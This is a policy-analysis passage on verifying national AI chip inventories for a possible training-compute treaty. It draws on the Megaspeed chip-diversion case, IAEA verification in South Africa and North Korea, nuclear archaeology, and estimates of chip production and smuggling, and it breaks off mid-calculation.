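Reading 585,000 identities every year would take a long time. Inspectors would more likely take the owners' lists and check a random sample of the entries. If they found no discrepancies, the ending inventory would be the number of chips the owners had listed.

The sample size depends on three numbers. N is the number of chips on the list, D is the number of missing chips that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β (beta) is the chance they accept of overlooking a loss that large. If inspectors check n chips, any one missing chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. All D missing chips have to stay out for the loss to go unnoticed, and the chance of that is about (1 − n/N)^D. Inspectors do not check the same chip twice, so replacing N with N − (D − 1)/2 makes the approximation more accurate. Setting the result equal to β and solving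 for n gives:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

For a list of 100,000 chips with 1,000 missing and a β of 5 per cent, the first bracket is 0.00299 and the second is 99,500.5, so n is about 298. Cutting β to 1 per cent raises the sample only to 458. Detecting smaller losses requires much larger samples. With β at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to check 2,950 chips to detect 100 missing, and nearly 26,000 to detect ten.

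The training limit therefore affects the inspectors' workload as well as the tolerance for hidden chips. The table below uses the one-year tolerances from the previous section, with all 585,000 chips assumed to be H100s and β still at 5 per cent.

| Ban on runs above | Diverted H100s that could reach it in a year | Chips to check out of 585,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 21 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 2,186 |
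| 10^24 | 80 | 21,500 |

If one team could check 200 chips a day, it would finish the first sample in a morning, the second in 11 days and the third in 108.

The formula assumes that every chip on the list has the same chance of selection and that the state cannot predict the choice. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 298 will include about three of them, so a state that saw the sample the night before would have to replace only those three to pass. It could take the replacements from its hidden stock, although an identity check would still catch them unless the state could fake their identities. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample on arrival, or as close to it as possible.

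The figure of 298 checks also depends on inspectors recognising every dummy they check. If they recognised only 80 per cent of them, they would need about 372 checks.

The formula also applies only if inspectors pick chips individually at random, though it would be more convenient to pick a hall and read every chip in it. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 100 halls of 1,000, and the state has emptied one hall. Inspectors who checked one randomly chosen hall in full would have a 1 per cent chance of choosing the emptied one. They would have to visit 95 halls to match the 95 per cent chance that 298 scattered checks provide. Scattered checks involve reading fewer chips than checking a single full hall, but they require more walking, and more travel if the halls are in different cities.

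Passing the test also does not mean that nothing is missing. If 200 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 298 would include none of them about 55 per cent of the time.

### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 catalogued

The nearest real case of someone comparing books with a physical count of AI chips involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company founded in 2023. It rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US export rules bar sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, but renting chips located elsewhere is generally legal.

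Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The imported hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. The figures come from a Bloomberg investigation, which took the import total from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a second-hand account by Crypto News Navigator.

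A company founded in 2023 presumably began with few chips or none, so the starting inventory is much less of a problem here than it would be for a state. If it was zero, the account is:

0 + 136,000 − removals − 86,000 = 50,000 − removals

Nobody has published the removals. Megaspeed may have lawfully resold some of the hardware or returned it to suppliers, which would make the difference smaller than 50,000.

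The dates may not match either. The import total runs to November 2025, but Epoch AI gives no date for Nvidia's count. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary continued for eight months, according to a New York Times account cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, and Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. At about $34,000 per GPU, the average in the customs figures, $787 million would buy some 23,000 GPUs. If Nvidia counted in June 2025, later deliveries could explain up to almost half of the gap, but probably less, since some arrived after November and newer chips tend to cost more.

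The GPU count is also a little uncertain, because Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, which somebody then converted into GPUs. For its estimate of national smuggling, Epoch AI converts the count again, into H100-equivalents. It assumes that 80 per cent of the 50,000 GPUs were B200s, a newer and faster model than the H100, and arrives at about 111,000. It also allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

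Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview on 29 October 2026 that there was nothing to find and that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). A complete count of deployed chips can still leave out chips in storage. Testifying to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that some chips at Megaspeed had still been in their boxes. Nvidia's staff thought Megaspeed did not want them to check some of those boxes, so Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*. Inspectors under a chip agreement would have to record the contents of any box they could not open as unverified. They would also want someone other than the seller to count the chips.

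At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about the count, because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly appearing in data centres in China, including a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The evidence for that is weaker than she suggested. Bloomberg found a GB300 rack listed as loan collateral at a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang (no relation). The loan papers gave a serial number, and a public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte would not tell the reporters who first bought it. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* notes that Bloomberg also said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware.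 The reporters could not establish whose stock the rack had come from, though a chip registry would have given them its last recorded owner.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November it said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs and assess its compliance with export rules, but it did not disclose how many it owned or which models, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia is still investigating.

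The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Neither had disclosed any charges against the company when they issued a joint statement in November, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. A week later, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology and should expect a refusal. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any hardware. After months of work, its officials had not established whether it had, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no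 evidence that the hardware had left the country.

The law firm's inventory could give a better ending figure than Nvidia's count if it lists every chip by serial number on a single date, including the ones in boxes. Investigators would still need records of every chip Megaspeed sold, returned or scrapped before they could say how many are missing.

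## How nuclear inspectors have tested a starting inventory after the fact

Annual accounts cannot reveal an omission from the first list, so inspectors who doubt that list have to examine the years before it. Nuclear inspectors did this in South Africa from 1991 and were largely satisfied in the end. They did the same in North Korea from 1992 and showed within months that the declaration was false, but they never learned how much plutonium it omitted.

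### Working backwards from production

The method treats the starting inventory as the closing balance of an older account that began at zero. A country has no home-made enriched uranium until its first enrichment plant starts up. If inspectors can work out what the plant made over its lifetime, they can calculate what the country should still have:

expected stock = lifetime production + imports − exports − uses − losses

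Inspectors then compare the result with the declaration. Suppose a state made 800 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, used 100 and declared 600. The calculation leaves 100 kilograms unexplained, wherever they are. A hidden stock cancels out in the annual balance but not in this calculation, because this calculation does not start from the state's own figure.

The state supplies most of the records and could falsify them, so inspectors look for several records of the same activity. A plant that secretly made an extra 100 kilograms of nuclear material would also have used more electricity, taken in more natural uranium and left more waste. To hide the extra production, the state would have to alter all of these records consistently.

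### What South Africa declared and opened

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October it sent the IAEA a list of the nuclear material and facilities it had held a month earlier. The list included highly enriched uranium, but the government would not publish the amount.

South Africa also did not disclose what the uranium had been for. It had built six nuclear weapons and begun a seventh, then dismantled them all. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991, eleven days before the safeguards agreement took effect, according to a conference paper by the corporation's head, Stumpf (1995). He argues that the treaty covers only future conduct, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended.

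The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. The corporation first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had made all of South Africa's highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors wanted more, and they obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second, larger plant that made reactor fuel, and a history of uranium movements, including imports. They spot-checked the records for consistency and studied in detail the periods when output rose or fell.

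Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African files went back to the mid-1970s. If the plant's managers had discarded their old files, as they were entitled to, the inspectors would have had little to work with.

The inspectors also visited every site they asked to see, including abandoned laboratories, a waste store and an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and took environmental samples at some of them. The corporation withheld one set of papers, the shipping documents for uranium it had imported without safeguards, to protect its suppliers. This made the import figure in the calculation less reliable. Low-enriched uranium has already had much of the enrichment work done, so a plant fed with secret imports of it could have made more weapons material than its records implied. The inspectors analysed samples for signs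 that this had happened and found none.

### Rebuilding the enriched-uranium balance

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits the uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a depleted residue, called tails, with less. The plant does not create or destroy uranium-235, so whatever is missing from the tails must have gone into the product, apart from any losses.

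Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used this principle to estimate the plant's output from outside. He worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and relied on figures the corporation had released, plus a figure for the tails from another source. The plant had left about 370,600 kilograms of tails, with an average of 0.456 per cent uranium-235. Cochran subtracted 37,000 kilograms for periods when the plant was starting up and yielding no product, 13,900 for research reactor fuel and 24,700 for power reactor fuel:

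370,600 − 37,000 − 13,900 − 24,700 = 295,000 kilograms of tails

Each kilogram of tails had given up 0.711 − 0.456 = 0.255 per cent of its weight in uranium-235:

295,000 × 0.00255 = 752 kilograms of uranium-235

The product would have contained another 6 kilograms even without enrichment, which brings the total to 758.

The least certain figure is the tails' average uranium-235 content, 0.456 per cent. Managers saw the tails as nearly worthless and had not measured them carefully. The uranium sat in layers in hundreds of cylinders (Stumpf mentions more than 270, Cochran some 600), and its uranium-235 content had ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent over the years. The corporation put the standard error of the average at 0.071 percentage points, which is 263 kilograms of uranium-235 across all 370,600 kilograms of tails. A range with about a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure is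 twice that, plus or minus 526 kilograms, or 21 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" at each of the two enrichment plants but did not publish the sizes. The corporation said the 526 kilograms were over five times the actual discrepancy at the pilot plant, so Cochran inferred that the discrepancy was below 105 kilograms. He thought it was probably above 88, since otherwise the corporation would have said more than six times. He therefore estimated that South Africa had declared about 662 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with the calculated 758.

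A gap of roughly 100 kilograms is well within an error of 526 kilograms, so it is not evidence of cheating. But it is also about four significant quantities, which Cochran estimated was enough for two more weapons of the South African type. A state that had hidden that much uranium could have produced the same figures. The corporation said the missing uranium was in the tails. Cochran pointed out that more careful measurement could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

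### From "no evidence" to "reasonable to conclude"

In September 1992 the inspectors reported finding "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete. They suggested that poor measurement of the tails might explain the discrepancy at the pilot plant.

One visit shows how little assurance that wording gives. At the Kalahari range, the inspectors saw a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. That was correct, because South Africa never tested one at the site. But according to Stumpf, South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed in 1987 over one of two shafts drilled for nuclear tests. This was apparently the same building. The 1992 report does not mention a shaft.

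The inspectors were already working on the discrepancy when President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine it. They made four more visits after the first report, went back through the records of particular production runs and shutdowns, and questioned the corporation's staff. The explanations they obtained substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which again gives no figure.

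Inspectors also tested the declaration by estimating how much the plant could have made. They examined many thousands of operating records, along with technical reports on problems, such as chemical losses, that had lowered its output. This check depended less on the badly measured tails. If the plant could not have produced much more than South Africa declared, any hidden stock had to be small.

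In a third check, the inspectors traced the uranium. The weapons builders had destroyed most of their classified documents by 23 March, the day before de Klerk's speech, but they had kept records of dismantling the uranium parts. The inspectors matched these against the corporation's accounts and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. They could not do the same for natural and depleted uranium, because nobody had recorded how much went into the programme.

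In September 1993 the agency used firmer wording. It said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed, and that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. This was a judgement about the evidence as a whole, whereas "no evidence" only describes the result of a search. The agency still did not say that South Africa had declared everything. The discrepancy at the larger plant remained unresolved, with a lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium.

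### Access beyond the legal minimum

The investigation took 21 months, by Stumpf's count, and much of it depended on permission that South Africa could have refused. The government had offered the IAEA visits "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". In 1993 the inspectors used this offer to visit ammunition depots, explosives ranges and a disused coal mine where the first device had been stored for a while. Inspectors on routine visits check declared nuclear material and would have had little reason to go to such places.

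The IAEA can demand a special inspection if it thinks a state's information is inadequate. Stumpf thought that such demands easily become confrontational and that openness works better. South Africa also had strong reasons to be open, because its government was negotiating the end of apartheid and wanted the country readmitted to international trade and diplomacy.

The inspectors were right to keep checking South Africa's figures despite its policy of openness, because that policy was already in place in 1992, when the country was still concealing its weapons programme. Generous access is still some evidence of honesty, because offering it is risky for a state with something to hide.

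A chip agreement should not depend on a government being as willing to cooperate as South Africa's was. Negotiators could require the most useful of South Africa's concessions, particularly access to old records and to sites that no longer contain any declared chips.

### North Korea: a false history and a refused inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single trial in 1990 at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

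The inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Inspectors can date plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 at nearly 5 per cent a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated.

The IAEA's analysts found residues of different ages, which was evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Residues from a single separation should all have had the same age. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had presented, although both supposedly came from the same operation.

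These results proved the declared history was false but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To estimate the amount, the inspectors needed to examine either the waste from the earlier separations or the reactor's fuel rods, which would have shown whether the operators had replaced part of the core.

In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold nuclear waste. American satellite photographs had helped identify them. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in April.

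North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but in the spring of 1994 the reactor's operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they wanted. Rods in different parts of a core absorb different numbers of neutrons, so inspectors can learn much less from a rod once its original position is unknown.

An agreement between North Korea and the United States in October 1994 froze the reactor but postponed the dispute over the first declaration until a replacement power plant was mostly built. The deal collapsed in 2002, before the plant reached that stage. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. American intelligence agencies had estimated that the undeclared plutonium was enough for one or two weapons, but inspectors never confirmed the amount.

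North Korea had agreed to the treaty that let the IAEA request a special inspection, but that right was of little use without a Security Council willing to enforce it. The unloading of the reactor shows that evidence can also be lost permanently during a delay, so a chip agreement needs a rule that freezes disputed equipment and records while the parties argue.

### Reading a reactor's past from its structure

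Records can be lost or forged, and fuel can be moved. In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), the physicist Steve Fetter proposed using evidence from the reactor's permanent parts, which are much harder to remove.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons strike the surrounding structure instead. In many of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, this structure is built from graphite blocks that stay in place for decades while operators replace the fuel many times. The graphite contains traces of elements such as boron and titanium, and neutrons change the proportions of their isotopes. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily than boron-11, so its share falls as the exposure grows.

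Analysts drill small samples from many points in the core and measure these proportions. They work out the total number of neutrons that passed through each point, then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made. Boron-10 is almost used up after a long exposure, so for reactors that ran for a long time they measure titanium or another element whose proportions change more slowly.

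Specialists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed the technique further and tried it on graphite from Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. Specialists generally expect an error of a few per cent in the lifetime total for graphite reactors. Much of the error comes from the model, because analysts have to know or assume how the fuel was arranged and how long each load stayed in the reactor. An owner could make the error larger by supplying false design information.

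Heavy-water reactors are harder to check because operators can drain and replace the liquid. *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (Gasner and Glaser, 2011) examined using metal parts of the core instead. If the reactor also made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, some of the neutrons produced no plutonium.

Fetter also suggested measuring the ratio of uranium-235 to a rarer isotope, uranium-234, in tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The ratio differs depending on whether the enrichment produced reactor fuel or weapons-grade material, so inspectors could use it to check whether an owner had mislabelled cylinders of tails.

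More recent work combines several kinds of evidence statistically. Antonio Figueroa and Malte Göttsche, at RWTH Aachen University, studied how to infer a reactor's history from the waste left after plutonium separation. In a Bayesian version of this approach, analysts simulate many possible histories, calculate what waste each would leave, and give more weight to those that match the measurements. This produces a range of plausible totals, each with a probability. The range can be wide because different histories sometimes leave nearly the same waste.

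These methods estimate only how much plutonium was produced. They cannot show where it went, so inspectors still have to account for everything the owner used or lost.

Data centres have no equivalent of reactor graphite. Once the chips are gone, nothing in the building's structure shows how many there were or how much computing they did. Electricity bills and network logs may survive, but an owner can destroy or alter them far more easily than a reactor core.

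### The error floor

Even an honest owner with full access to its own plants may be unable to account for all its material. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, a history of the government's plutonium since 1944. The government had produced or acquired about 111 tonnes and had 99.5 tonnes left in 1994. Recorded uses and losses, including nuclear tests, waste and radioactive decay, explained most of the difference, but the department could not account for the other 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities.

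The department attributed the 2.8 tonnes of unaccounted-for plutonium to causes such as measurement errors, material stuck in pipes, and mistakes in early estimates of what the reactors had made. This explanation is plausible because the industry began in wartime with crude instruments, but a foreign inspector could not have told the discrepancy from a secret reserve.

The missing plutonium was only 2.5 per cent of the total. A large stock turns even a small percentage into a large amount. Suppose inspectors could reconstruct the past production of a country with 100 tonnes of plutonium to within 2 per cent:

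100,000 kilograms × 0.02 = 2,000 kilograms
2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 significant quantities

For a country that had made only 40 kilograms, the same 2 per cent would be 0.8 kilograms, a tenth of a significant quantity. Reconstruction can therefore show whether a small programme has declared all its material, but in a large programme it could miss enough for an arsenal.

The same arithmetic applies to chips. For each proposed training limit, the table gives the largest national stock for which a 2 per cent error would not exceed the number of hidden H100s that could reach that limit in a year.

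| Ban on runs above | Hidden H100s that could reach it in a year | Largest stock that a 2 per cent error allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 4 million |
| 10^25 | 800 | 40,000 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 4,000 |

A stock of 500,000 chips is small enough only for the 10^27 limit. An error as bad as South Africa's, where 526 kilograms was 69 per cent of the estimated output, would be too large for all three limits.

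### Why it worked in South Africa

South Africa was an unusually easy case. The stock of highly enriched uranium was small, and all of it came from one plant that had closed before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could still sample the tails, and the people who had run the plant were available to explain odd entries in the records. When the uranium balance proved too imprecise, the inspectors could also compare the declaration with the plant's capacity.

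It mattered most that there was only one plant, because reconstruction covers only the production that inspectors know about. A second, secret plant would not have appeared in the records they examined. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb using undeclared facilities. For chips, manufacturers' records offer the best hope of revealing production that inspectors don't know about.

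Other conditions are less likely to hold for chips. Chips pass through resellers and change owners, the stock keeps growing while inspectors study it, and a chip gives off no radiation that could show it was once in a room. A government that declares its chips because a rival insisted may also cooperate less than one trying to end its isolation.

Inspectors are more likely to be able to check a starting inventory later if they keep their own records from the start. Military strikes interrupted inspections in Iran in June 2025, but the IAEA still has its earlier counts of tagged uranium cylinders. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) suggests using those counts as a reference for rebuilding the uranium account.

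The IAEA lost most of the detailed papers from its South African work. It had kept them locked at its headquarters and shared them with no member state, according to Kelley (2020), a member of the team, in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. When people looked for the papers in 2004, after several office moves and retirements, they found almost nothing. Some files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the next year. The agency can still cite its 1993 conclusion, but nobody can now recheck most of the work behind it. A chip inspectorate should keep at least one sealed copy of its working papers outside its own offices.

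## Estimating the starting stock from chip production, sales and trade

Nuclear inspectors rebuilt old inventories from the records of the plants that had made the material. Investigators can attempt the same calculation for chips:

stock = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − retirements

A handful of companies make nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them publish accounts, which gives AI chip inspectors one advantage over nuclear inspectors. But those accounts report sales in dollars rather than numbers of chips, and they don't show where the chips go after the first buyer.

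### From wafer to server

Factories make AI chips by printing circuits on silicon wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across, and cutting them into small rectangles called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced dies. It knows how many wafers it made for each customer, but outsiders see only its revenue from each generation of manufacturing process. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process, which at $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

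Converting wafers into chips takes three more figures:

chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging

Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 per cent of dies made on advanced processes work. At that rate, 10,000 wafers with room for 30 chips each would yield 150,000 to 255,000 chips before packaging. A factory could therefore hide chips by reporting good dies as scrap, so inspectors would need to see the scrap. Total wafer output is also a poor guide to the number of AI chips. The four main American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2025, so an error of 1 per cent in the total would equal about 10 per cent of their share.

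High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the die and feeds it data, is a better guide. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and the same four designers used about 90 per cent of the 2025 supply by value. If investigators know how much memory each chip model needs, they can work out how much the known designers should have bought, then look for whoever bought the rest.

This method has already worked once, at least roughly. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign 36 per cent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December, the month American restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect. Those stacks would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the unassigned share fell to 15 per cent. Epoch AI treats the unassigned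 share as a rough signal because it can also include idle capacity, warehouse stock and mistakes in the model.

At the packaging stage, a factory mounts the die and the memory on a common base. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. This looks like the best place to count, because the chip is almost finished and few other products use the process. In the older version of CoWoS, 95 to 99 per cent of packages work, so few working chips could be passed off as scrap. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders depend on industry analysts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan's figure includes other designs by Google's partner Broadcom.

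With access to company records, inspectors could compare the stages of production. Suppose TSMC made dies for 1,000,000 chips, the memory makers delivered enough HBM for 1,050,000, and the packaging plant shipped 970,000. The plant should be able to show inspectors the remaining 30,000 sets of dies and 80,000 sets of memory, either as scrap or in a warehouse. Inspectors would have to allow for delays. Epoch AI assumes that a die leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. If inspectors compared dies and sales from the same quarter while output was growing, they would find more dies than chips sold, even if nothing were missing.

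The finished chips then go to companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers. An assembler should be able to list the chips in each server and name the buyer. Nvidia usually records its revenue when it delivers to the assembler, so its accounts do not show who ends up with the chips. About a fifth of its revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. In a filing that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia says it estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders and other sources.

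After the first sale, records depend on whoever owns the chip, and they get worse as the number of possible owners grows. A large cloud company will have an asset register for its auditors, while a dealer who sold forty servers for cash may have no records.

### Turning revenue into chips and owners

The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes databases of AI chip sales and ownership. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI splits the company's quarterly revenue among chip models using its remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from a model in one quarter, a price of $25,000 would mean 400,000 chips, while $27,500 would mean about 364,000.

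The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has said several times that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides that half using financial analysts' estimates, which gives Microsoft about 21 per cent of the data-centre total and Meta about 13 per cent in 2025. It then checks these shares against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from an original 11 per cent because that figure would have meant a falling share of Meta's budget going to Nvidia during an AI building boom.

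The method works well for owners that publish a lot. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the added power by the consumption of each chip model to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 installed chips. Renting those out at market prices would have earned about $4.9 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Including chips that were probably awaiting installation, Epoch AI estimates a total of 507,000 to 534,000.

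The range is much wider for owners that publish less. For example, Meta's share of AMD's chips in 2025 could be from 30 to 60 per cent. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch AI's separate data on computing clusters and treat the figures for China as a lower bound because coverage is limited.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Epoch AI divided up revenue and did not follow individual chips, so a company's true total could differ from its assigned one without anyone noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten's description of the 15.7 million as traced to their owners therefore overstates what Epoch AI did.

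The figures also record who owns the chips, while a declaration under the draft treaty would cover the chips in a country's territory. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a second database that uses customs records to estimate where chips have gone. It places 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). Six months earlier, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had given Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. The lower figure covers legal purchases and domestic chips up to the end of 2025 and leaves out smuggling. Because the two figures measure different things, a negotiator who picked one without reading the definitions could be wrong by a factor of two.

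### A million chips, or several million H100s

A 5 per cent error in the world total would be a very good result for a method built on prices and analysts' reports. Five per cent of that total, 20.2 million chips, is 1.01 million, nearly as many as Epoch AI assigned to China.

The error in computing capacity could be larger or smaller, depending on which chips it affects. Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for recent production to convert a million chips of each kind.

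| A million chips like these | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 0.59 million |
| Google's chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 million |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 3.9 million |

Chip counts and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because their world totals were close. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's April figures gave Google 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. That is close to the 20.2 million chips, but the totals will diverge because newer chips are faster.

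Estimates of the starting stock will also go out of date quickly. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists an update of the sales data from 24 November 2026. If that growth continued and the parties took a year after the starting date to negotiate access, an estimate for that date would cover less than half of the computing capacity in place when inspectors arrived.

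The ownership figures leave out unsold chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers once licences came through. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so the computing power of this stock roughly equalled Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China. An agreement would have to specify who declares chips that a manufacturer has finished but not sold.

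### Chips that left the books

Smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers with some of the AI chips that American export rules have blocked since October 2022. Manufacturers' accounts record these chips as sales to other buyers. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways, using evidence from both ends of the trade.

One estimate starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and the press that involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Megaspeed and employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90 per cent of that capacity, but the figures for both are uncertain. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but they explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI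 therefore reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have arrived.

To account for diversion that nobody had noticed, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about 25 per cent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It based this guess on tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent is detected. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, though a tax authority can audit people at random and nobody can do that to smugglers.

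This estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the median corresponds to about 130,000 in known and genuine cases. With the same cases, the total would be 1.3 million if the true detection rate were 10 per cent and about 160,000 if it were 80 per cent. The full model also varies the other assumptions and gives a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

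The other estimate starts with resale inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal and dealers advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied a number of dealers (38 to 150 for 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000). The geometric middle of each range gives:

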